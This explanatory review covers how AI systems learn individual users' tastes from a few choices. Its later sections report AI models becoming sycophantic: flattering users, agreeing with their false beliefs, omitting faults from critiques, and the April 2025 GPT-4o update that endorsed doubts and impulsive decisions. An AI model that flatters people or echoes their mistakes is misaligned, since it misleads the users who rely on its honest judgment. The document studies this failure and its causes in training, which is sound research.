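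*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a user's taste by having her choose between two replies to each request. The model writes both replies word by word. One follows the current estimate of her taste, and the other also favours words whose effect on her is uncertain. Her choice then updates the estimate. Qu and colleagues tested the method on users simulated by GPT-4o, with wishes as simple as "concise" or "uplifting", so it is uncertain how well it would work for people with subtler tastes.

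### How much the borrowing helps

In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, a reward model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy, while PReF reached a useful level in 10 to 20. PReF's replies beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after five answers and 85% after 20. GPT-4o played the users, each of whom had two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as formal or informal and verbose or concise. This is an easy case, because PReF's features had to capture only the differences the researchers had built in.

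The 67% win rate over GPT-4o's default replies came from 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific or technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each compared 30 pairs of replies. The first 15 comparisons were used to learn the volunteer's weights and the last 15 to test them, though the volunteers didn't know this. Each test pair contained GPT-4o's default reply and a version of it revised to suit the learned weights. The 95% confidence interval runs from 57% to 77%, so an advantage is likely but its size is uncertain. Some volunteers preferred the personalized reply nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent.

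The study didn't compare a reply tailored to one volunteer with a reply tailored to another, so we can't know how much, if any, of the 67% reflects taste the volunteers shared. If most of these volunteers liked livelier or more confident writing than GPT-4o's default, a revision in that direction would have beaten the default for nearly everyone.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, arrived independently at the same architecture and asked how many other people a system needs to borrow from. Suppose m raters each give n answers. For a given reward model, the gap between its average loss on these raters and its average loss on people in general is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

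(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))]

where g = ln(2/δ). The loss measures how badly the model predicts choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. W is how much it varies between one rater's answers, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. More answers from each rater shrink only W/n. More raters shrink the whole expression.

If δ is 5%, W is 0.04 and B is 0.01, the bound is 0.043 for 100 raters who give 100 answers each. Even with unlimited answers from the same raters, it would fall only to 0.042. With 10,000 raters who give one answer each, it would be 0.006, for the same total number of answers as in the first case. A developer who wants to learn what people in general are like should therefore spread the questions over many people rather than a few. In practice there is a limit to this, because one answer per person can't show how a person's answers relate to each other.

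Barreto and colleagues tested their reward features on synthetic users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable qualities of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model never saw these qualities and had to learn features from other users' choices. After 10 answers from a new user, it predicted about 70% of her choices, and about 30 answers were enough for it to adapt well. When the features were instead learned without regard to who had made each choice, fitting individual weights on them did no better than a model with no personalization. Pooling data may therefore lose the differences between users that personalization needs.

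They also replaced the synthetic users with reward models that other developers had trained on real people's choices. With 50 answers to adapt to, reward features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each of these models represents the average preferences of a group, and the researchers had removed the examples on which nearly all the models agreed. The result therefore applies to cases of real disagreement and gives little indication of how often they arise.

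### An error in the most striking result

Bose and colleagues reported an especially large gain on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged replies from 21 language models. They fitted the shared features on 643 participants and tested on another 643. With about four comparisons from each new participant, their method predicted 71% of the remaining choices, compared with 61% for a reward model that made the same predictions for everyone. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new user, the advantage was only two to six percentage points.

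Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the released code. It passed the chosen reply to the model as ordinary text, but the rejected reply as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected reply by its punctuation in both the training and test pairs. The model scored about 98% when they ran the code as released, but about 59% after they corrected the formatting, no better than the generic reward model it started from.

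Bose and colleagues had published a different figure from the 98%, but correspondence with them indicated that the error had affected their published accuracies too. The 71% is therefore not good evidence that four answers are enough.

### How heavily the prior weighs

If most people agree, a few answers should bring only a small gain. Suppose that 90% of users want frank critiques, and that each answer reflects a user's taste 70% of the time. A new user picks the gentle critique twice. By Bayes' rule, each pick multiplies the odds that she wants frank critiques by 30/70. Those odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to about 3.9 to 1 after the first pick and 1.7 to 1 after the second. A third gentle pick would bring them below even.

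| Share of users with the common taste | Belief after 1 contrary answer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 90% | 79% | 62% | 41% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 89% |

So if 90% of users like frankness, there is still a 62% probability that a user who gives two contrary answers likes it too. If the assumptions hold, about 62 of every 100 users who give two contrary answers have the common taste and happened to answer out of character. The assumption that the answers are independent is doubtful, though. If a user gave both on the same bad evening, they should count for less than two independent answers.

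Among 1,000 such users, a system that assumes everyone has the common taste is correct for about 900. After three answers from each user, the best it can do is switch only for those who gave three contrary answers, which makes it correct for about 910. The improvement in predicting choices is even smaller, because users choose against their own taste 30% of the time. Assuming the common taste for everyone predicts 66.0% of choices. Three answers from each user raise this to 66.4% and five to 67.0%, while knowing everyone's taste perfectly would give 70%.

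If users are evenly split, three answers let the system identify the taste of 78% of them, up from 50%. Barreto and colleagues make a similar point with a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. Giving everyone the more popular reply always disappoints the other 49%. Personalization therefore helps most where people are divided, and an average over all requests may hide a large benefit on a few of them.

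### A null result with real people

Eldagla and colleagues built a method that measures the value of the individual part directly. Reward Basis Decomposition writes each user's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The researchers fit both parts in a single training run, with a penalty that kept the deviations small unless the data supported larger ones. To test whether the personal part improved the predictions, they then set every deviation to zero and checked whether the predictions got worse.

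They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a larger collection of choices from five countries. They took 200 English-speaking users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model was about three percentage points more accurate than the generic reward model at predicting held-out choices. Removing all the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the variation between runs, so the improvement came entirely from modeling the average user better.

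The deviations produced no benefit even after the penalty was removed, which suggests that the penalty was not suppressing real differences. They also produced no benefit for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, so having too few answers does not seem to explain the result either.

The researchers then simulated a cold start. They learned the shared part from 140 users and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60. With no personal answers, the population average predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. Adapting to 5 comparisons lowered this to 65.4%, and adapting to 50 gave 66.1%. The 1.2-point drop at 5 comparisons is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that adapting does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

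A null result might only mean that the method can't detect individual tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on artificial ones. They made up 60 users with conflicting tastes, and fitting a separate direction for each user raised accuracy on a trial run from 52% to 91%. In a second test, they kept PRISM's real replies but replaced part of the real preference signal with an artificial one that gave two groups of users opposite preferences. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can recover a strong individual preference from about as much data as PRISM offers.

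By the calculation in the previous section, a rare taste like the one described there would improve predictions by about one point after five answers, which an experiment with 60 new users could easily miss. But more than 200 comparisons should be enough to identify such a taste, and the gain for users with that many would approach four points. The null result for these users is therefore fairly strong evidence that the datasets don't contain large, consistent personal differences that this method can represent.

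The method describes every reply by a list of 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model, which its developers had trained to give each reply one score for everybody. If those numbers leave out what people disagree about, no choice of weights can recover it. The planted tastes can't rule this out, because the researchers defined them in terms of the same numbers. Eldagla and colleagues say that weaker preferences, or preferences encoded in another way, may exist in the data. A taste might also depend on the topic. If someone wants bluntness about code and gentleness about poetry, one set of weights would average the two. Some of the remaining errors may just be noise in people's answers.

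The contrast with PReF is smaller than it looks because the two studies used different kinds of replies. Shenfeld and colleagues learned from replies that a model had generated to differ in tone and length, and they personalized new replies by adjusting those same traits. Eldagla and colleagues predicted choices between whatever replies the datasets contained. A handful of answers can reveal a taste if the questions isolate it and the features describe it, but the same number of answers about ordinary replies may reveal almost nothing beyond what most people like.

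### Recognizing a reply that suits someone

A correct guess about a user is useful only if the system can tell which reply suits her. *Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and accompanied by a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. Each question has two replies, one that covers these points and one that avoids them. Human raters gave the replies that cover the points nearly 5 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others about 1.5.

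The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right reply at most 75.94% of the time in any subject area. In the main test the models received no information about the user, so this score shows how often a general idea of a good reply matches what a particular person wants, rather than skill at personalization. Part of the score may also reflect ordinary quality, since the raters found the rejected replies somewhat less helpful (about 4.4 against 4.9).

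*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a written description of the user, so they did not have to infer preferences. In each of 8,298 test cases, the model chose which of two replies suited that person better. The best models scored over 90% on the easy cases but only about 71% on the hardest, where guessing would give 50%. Human evaluators agreed only moderately on these hardest cases, so the right answers were debatable. Models that reason at length before answering had no clear advantage. An explicit description of the user improved scores, but relevant extracts from the user's records were no better than no information at all. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

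Both benchmarks use replies written for the purpose, and PersonaFeedback's users are mostly invented. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) instead started from 550 real conversations from 50 people. A model extracted lasting facts and preferences from each person's conversations. Human annotators rejected or doubted these about 22 percentage points more often than those it extracted from artificial conversations. The annotators and several models then judged which of the extracted facts and preferences should affect the reply to a new request. The annotators chose about 20%, while the models chose 40% to 60%.

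Finally, models wrote replies using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators rated the personalized reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. Replies from the strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly higher than generic ones on average. Language model judges rated personalized replies higher than people did. Some rated a reply higher simply for mentioning a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", which made no difference to the human ratings.

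This is a warning about evaluations in which one language model plays the user and another the judge, as in much of the work on few-shot personalization. But the annotators were not the people in the conversations. They could tell whether a reply seemed presumptuous or padded, but had to guess what the user would have wanted, so some replies they thought no better might have pleased the user.

### When a prior is a stereotype

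Every method in this section judges a new user partly by what other people are like, which is unavoidable with only five answers. Stereotypes do this too, but one difference is whether the belief changes with the evidence at the proper rate. In the example, three contrary answers are enough to overturn a 90% prior. A system would be stereotyping the user, even though the 90% was accurate, if it kept the same belief after ten contrary answers or never offered a gentle critique that gave her a chance to contradict it.

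The choice of group also affects the result. Suppose that 90% of all users want frank critiques, but only half of those who write fiction for pleasure do. After the same two contrary answers, the belief that Ana wants frankness is 62% if the system compares her with everyone and 16% if it compares her with hobby writers. Both priors are accurate for their group. The narrower group seems more relevant to her, but as groups get narrower, a system usually has data on fewer members and the figure becomes less reliable. Bose and colleagues object to sorting people by demographics or personality because members of a group differ among themselves. Individual weights avoid fixed categories, but they can only combine features that other users' choices have revealed. If someone cares about a quality that hardly anyone else notices, the system may never learn this, however many answers they give.

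The errors also fall unevenly. After three answers from each of the 1,000 users in the example, the system misjudges about 3% of those with the common taste and 66% of those with the rare one. No rule that uses the same answers would make fewer mistakes overall. A developer could still accept more mistakes in total to misjudge fewer users with the rare taste, particularly if an unwanted frank critique does more harm than an unwanted gentle one.

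Stereotyping is hardest to defend when the system has put the user in the wrong group. In more than half of the extracted statements that Zhang and colleagues' annotators doubted, the model had inferred a lasting trait from slight evidence. For example, a request for one translation became the claim that the user was learning French. An assistant that stores this claim will then attribute language learners' tastes to someone who may only have needed to read a letter. In a small trial on 250 such statements, Zhang and colleagues had a second model flag the unsupported ones and sent these back for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

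## Why pleasing replies look like wanted replies

A system could predict Ana's choices between critiques perfectly and still write critiques she would come to regret. Her choices depend partly on what a critique is worth to her and partly on how pleasant it is to read, and a system that learns only from her choices mixes the two.

### Value plus flattery

Let v be what a critique is worth to Ana by her reflective preference. Let f be the amount of flattery in it, meaning whatever wins her approval in the moment without adding anything she would later endorse. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model is

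log-odds of choosing A over B = (v(A) − v(B)) + β(f(A) − f(B))

where β now stands for how strongly flattery sways her. The right-hand side is also the difference between v(A) + βf(A) and v(B) + βf(B). So a reward model that fits her choices perfectly gives each critique the score

r = v + βf

apart from a constant that changes nothing. The fit gives no warning, because this score predicts her choices as well as any score could.

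Suppose a frank critique has a value of 1.0 and no flattery, while a flattering one has a value of 0.4 and one unit of flattery. If β is 0.8, the frank critique scores 1.0 and the flattering one scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Ana picks the flattering critique 55% of the time, though it is worth less to her. Xing shows more generally that when people consistently like some feature, the fitted scores rank a pair wrongly whenever that liking favours the worse option by more than the difference in value that people notice.

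One wrong choice between two critiques does little damage, but a system that writes critiques to maximize the score can do much more. Suppose, as in the example, that leaving a fault out of the critique lowers its value to Ana by 0.6 and adds one unit of flattery. With β at 0.8, each omission raises the score by 0.2. For a story with five faults, the critique that mentions none of them scores 1.0 higher than the one that lists them all, but is worth 3.0 less to Ana. If β were 0.5, each omission would lower the score by 0.1, and the system would list all five faults. The system adds flattery whenever another unit lowers the value by less than β, so a modest change in β can switch it from listing every fault to listing none.

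The same sentence of praise can be valuable to one writer, who will still be glad of it next week, and flattery to another, who will later wish she had heard about the faults in her work.

### Three readings with the same probability

In the pairs that Ana saw, the warm critique was gentler and also left out the faults. With invented numbers, each of the first three readings makes her log-odds of picking it exactly 1:

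| Reading | Warm critique's lead in value | Effect of flattery | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She wants faults named gently | 1.6 for the wording, −0.6 for the missing faults | 0 | 1.0 |
| (b) She enjoys praise that she will regret | −0.6 for the missing faults | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| (c) She wants encouragement and will still endorse it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Under all three, she picks the warm critique 73% of the time, and picks it twice in a row 53% of the time. A system that started with probabilities of 50% for (a), 20% for (b) and 30% for (c) would therefore keep those probabilities no matter how many of her picks it observed.

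Distinguishing between (a), (b) and (c) therefore depends on the prior, which should reflect how often people's choices actually reward flattery.

### Do people's choices reward flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 choices from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, polite and concise they were. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed equal. On new pairs, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

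Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which of two replies was preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No feature had a large effect. The strongest raised the chance of being preferred by about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.24 if the two replies differ by one unit of flattery.

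It is unclear how much of this effect was flattery. GPT-4 had to pick the reply that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and a reply can do that by respecting a genuine preference, rightly agreeing with a correct belief, or repeating a mistake.

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took account of whether the user was right. Their grader, a language model, first gives each claim the user makes one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. The last label covers private experiences, such as the user's boss yelling at them that day. The grader then scores the reply's agreeability as a strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral reply (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) or explicit validation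 (6). It flags inappropriate agreement if the reply fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Three of the researchers labelled 299 examples by hand, and the grader matched their majority label 92% of the time.

The researchers applied the grader to three datasets of human choices. The gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

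| Dataset | Who made the choices | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this advantage came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gaps were +14.5, +14.2 and +4.1 points respectively. Counting only inappropriate agreement shrank the gaps to +2.3, +2.0 and +0.1. Preferred replies were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points. So people favoured agreeable replies partly because they reasonably disliked unwarranted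 corrections.

The datasets differed most where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. On these claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the choices depend on who makes them and under what instructions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for whichever reply they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study diverse values and may have led annotators to think about values more explicitly. The exact figures may be imprecise, because the study reports any group with more than 100 comparisons, and in a group near that size, chance alone could move the gap by more than ten points.

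Both studies examined HH-RLHF, and their results are compatible. Sharma and colleagues found that agreeable replies win more often there, and the newer study shows that this preference is much weaker where agreement would be wrong. On average, β seems to be small and positive, and it seems to vary widely between settings. Reading (b) therefore has a modest prior probability, and a system would be wrong to assume that users in general want flattery.

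Raters can also reward agreement without enjoying it. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive reply that endorsed a common misconception and a reply that explained why it was false. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves, so the persuasive reply did not flatter them, and they couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes are better explained by difficulty telling which reply was better than by a taste for flattery. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 made similar mistakes, scoring the sycophantic reply above the detailed correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

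### How training enlarges a small bias

If flattery wins only 55% of comparisons, one might expect a model trained on them to flatter only slightly more than half the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why it can flatter far more often. Developers usually train a model to raise its score while limiting how far it may drift from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each reply by

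exp(t × r)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score, and t is the optimization pressure, which grows as developers relax the limit.

In the earlier example, the flattering critique scored 0.2 more than the frank one. If the model can write only these two critiques, the formula gives the following shares of flattering ones:

| Optimization pressure t | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
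|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

The second column shows how a slight lead in people's choices can become an almost fixed habit. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model already confident in its answer has little room to shift. The last column is consistent with this at low pressure, but enough pressure overcomes even a 1% start.

Their main theorem is that training makes the model agree more often with users who state a false belief if and only if agreement correlates positively with exp(t × r) among the original model's replies. At low pressure, agreeing replies must score higher on average than correcting ones. At high pressure, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can be enough.

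Training on people's choices can make a model agree less even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose that agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 in the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so their average is about −0.1. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, gentle training on these choices would make the model agree less, because strong disapproval of very bad agreeing replies in the tenth kind outweighs a mild preference for agreement in the others.

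Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score replies higher for agreeing with a user's mistake or for correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one, and for each they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Optimizing harder, by choosing from more candidates, amplified the reward model's existing tendency, so sycophantic replies became more common on questions where agreement had scored higher and less common where correction had.

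That tendency varies widely between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined general-knowledge questions that each model had judged correctly on its own. It reports that when a user suggested a wrong answer, one model switched to it in 22% of cases and another in 55%.

Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies made an assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback on an argument to whether the user liked the argument. The second result is closer to Ana's situation, since she is asking for an opinion of her own work.

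A reward can favour agreement even when no person has made a choice. Developers also use language models as judges, with a written rubric that describes a good reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They had a model from Anthropic write two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one emphasizing its opposite. The model's instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

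The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended. Models trained on a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, so emphasizing the values added about two points.

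This effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a judge's idea of kindness can include agreement, which training then amplifies, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

When a user holds a false belief, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with it. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the two-critique example it would be 0.2, the lead that flattery had gained. But the method requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. There is no comparable standard for how much encouragement Ana should want, and under reading (c) the penalty would remove something she values.

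### When warmth brings agreement with it

Under reading (a), Ana wants gentle wording and a full list of faults. Even if the system infers this correctly, it has to soften the wording without changing anything else, which may be harder than it sounds.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to write more warmly. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. This training used no reward model and no comparisons between replies, so the models were not learning what people had approved of.

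The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' rate. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without stating a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user both stated a false belief and expressed emotion. Most of the models performed about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable.

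Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which suggests that warmth was responsible rather than the extra training. One possible explanation is that the models had learned from human writing that people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they are being kind. Rewriting might also have removed some corrections from the replies without the researchers noticing, since they compared only a sample of 50 with the originals.

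A system could therefore identify Ana's taste correctly and still flatter her without being asked. The risk may be greatest when she writes on a sad evening, which is also when she would most welcome gentle wording. The effect isn't inevitable, since telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they did not test this.

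### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it thought this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

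In the model above, the ratings measured value plus flattery, and giving them more weight raised β. This explanation is plausible, but the episode was not a controlled test of it, because the update also changed how the language model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment and thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had contributed together.

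OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the sycophancy. The company had given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use with those for the old model. The users seemed to like the update. These measures were all approval signals, so a more flattering model could do well on them for the same reason it did well in training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and later said it would add one.

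OpenAI also pointed out in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That is a good argument for personalization, but a personalized system that learns from the same ratings will face the same confound with each user.

### Does learning from one person make it worse?

A reward model fitted to everyone's choices applies roughly the average β to every user, while a personal reward model uses each user's own. Suppose β is 0.2 for nine users and 2.8 for a tenth, and that leaving out a fault lowers value by 0.6 for each unit of flattery, as before. The average β is 0.46, which is below 0.6, so the shared model would list the faults for all ten users. Personal models would list them for nine users and leave them out for the tenth, who is the most susceptible to praise.

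A shared model can also flatter more people than personal models would. If nine users have a β of 0.8 and the tenth has a β of 0, the average is 0.72, and the shared model would flatter all ten, while a personal model would spare the tenth. Personalization therefore directs flattery towards the people most swayed by it, but doesn't necessarily increase the total. None of these studies measured how much β varies from person to person. Having only a few answers from a user also limits the damage at first, because a system with a strong prior will stay close to the average after the user picks two warm replies.

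In few-shot inference, the person who wrote the request usually judges the replies too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic rewards than independent judging does, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. Pride could have a similar effect on Ana, who has more at stake in a critique of her story than a stranger would.

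They did not test the conjecture, and the Meta study offers only weak support for it. On invalid moral claims, the preference for agreement was much stronger among Chatbot Arena's real users than among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were only playing the user. But the overall gap was slightly larger among the crowdworkers, and the two datasets also differ in their requests and replies.

More direct evidence comes from models that receive information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agreed more when they had a user profile, though GPT 5.1 did not. The Meta study also found an increase when it placed a matching profile before the request. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Giving a model information about a user can therefore increase sycophancy,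 but these results do not show what happens when a system infers her tastes from a few of her own choices.

A direct test would have each person choose between replies to their own requests, and between replies to other people's requests. Researchers could fit one reward model to ten choices of the first kind and another to ten of the second, use each model to produce new replies for the same person, and count how many corrections the person needed but didn't get in each set.

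## What clicks say about wants

Developers of recommender systems faced this problem before developers of AI assistants did, and they had far more data. A video site can record every click and every minute watched by millions of people. If its developers assume that people watch what they want to watch, they will conclude that people who watch more benefit more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this can harm users even if the company's only aim is to please them. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

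### An impulsive part and a deliberate part

Their model splits one user into two decision makers. The deliberate part decides whether to open the site, and has a fair idea of what a visit will be like. The impulsive part reacts to each item, and whenever an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. The deliberate part can end the visit only after an item that leaves the impulsive part cold. Four numbers describe a visit:

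- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate part while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate part still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive part, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

At first, the deliberate part gains v − W from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then it has had enough, but the user keeps going until an item fails to hook the impulsive part, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives

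average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose Ana goes to a video site for lessons on writing dialogue, and that v = 3 and W = 1. The table shows what happens as the company changes the videos it offers her.

| Videos on offer | p | q | Average length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
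| Original selection | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Original, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

A visit in which she watches five videos may be worth 1 to her or 10, and its length doesn't show which. If a company kept making its videos harder to stop watching, her visits would grow from two videos to six, and then she would quit.

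Videos that make Ana want to watch another can also be better videos. If v rises with p, so that v = 3 + 2p, her benefit peaks at 5, when p is 0.5 and she watches three videos. But her visits keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.88, when she watches nine or ten videos and gains nothing.

Ana can watch more and benefit less even when she isn't acting on impulse. Two videos worth 4 each would give her a net benefit of 6, while a padded series of five worth 1.5 each would give her 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement (the amount people watch) is a nearly ideal target if nothing on the site is very moreish and everything on it has about the same value.

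### Changes that expose the difference

Visit lengths alone can't separate p from q, but some changes to the site can. A suggested break interrupts the impulsive part and lets the deliberate part decide. When p is 0.75, Ana would rather have skipped three of her five videos, so a break will often end her visit. When p is 0 and q is 0.8, a break will make little difference. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish.

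The company can also look at who stays away. W is higher on busy days. By the formula, Ana will open the site with the much more moreish videos only when W is below 1.2, but she will open the site whose videos stay interesting for longer whenever W is below 3. So longer visits by fewer people are a warning sign. Surveys can also help, because as visits get longer, satisfaction must eventually fall if p is greater than q and eventually rise if q is greater.

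These tests all rely on assumptions about what a break or a survey answer means, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these assumptions can't come from behaviour alone. They also choose to count the preferences of the user's deliberate part as the user's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) measured the gap in an audit of Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for each user by predicting engagement, such as replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the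 user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet from both sets, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the spread among tweets in the chronological feed. The engagement ranking showed angrier tweets, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Its tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 SD each, and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

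Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. But users rated the tweets it chose only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, and rated the political ones lower, by 0.18 SD. So engagement was a weak guide to what users said they wanted in general, and a misleading one for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by those answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but also narrower. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's opponents, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without this narrowing, but that rule came from the researchers' idea of a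 good feed, not from the users' answers.

This last analysis was exploratory, and the engagement ranking had already picked about half of the tweets the analysis could use. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody asked them again a week later, so their answers are evidence of stated preferences, which may differ from the preferences they would have on reflection.

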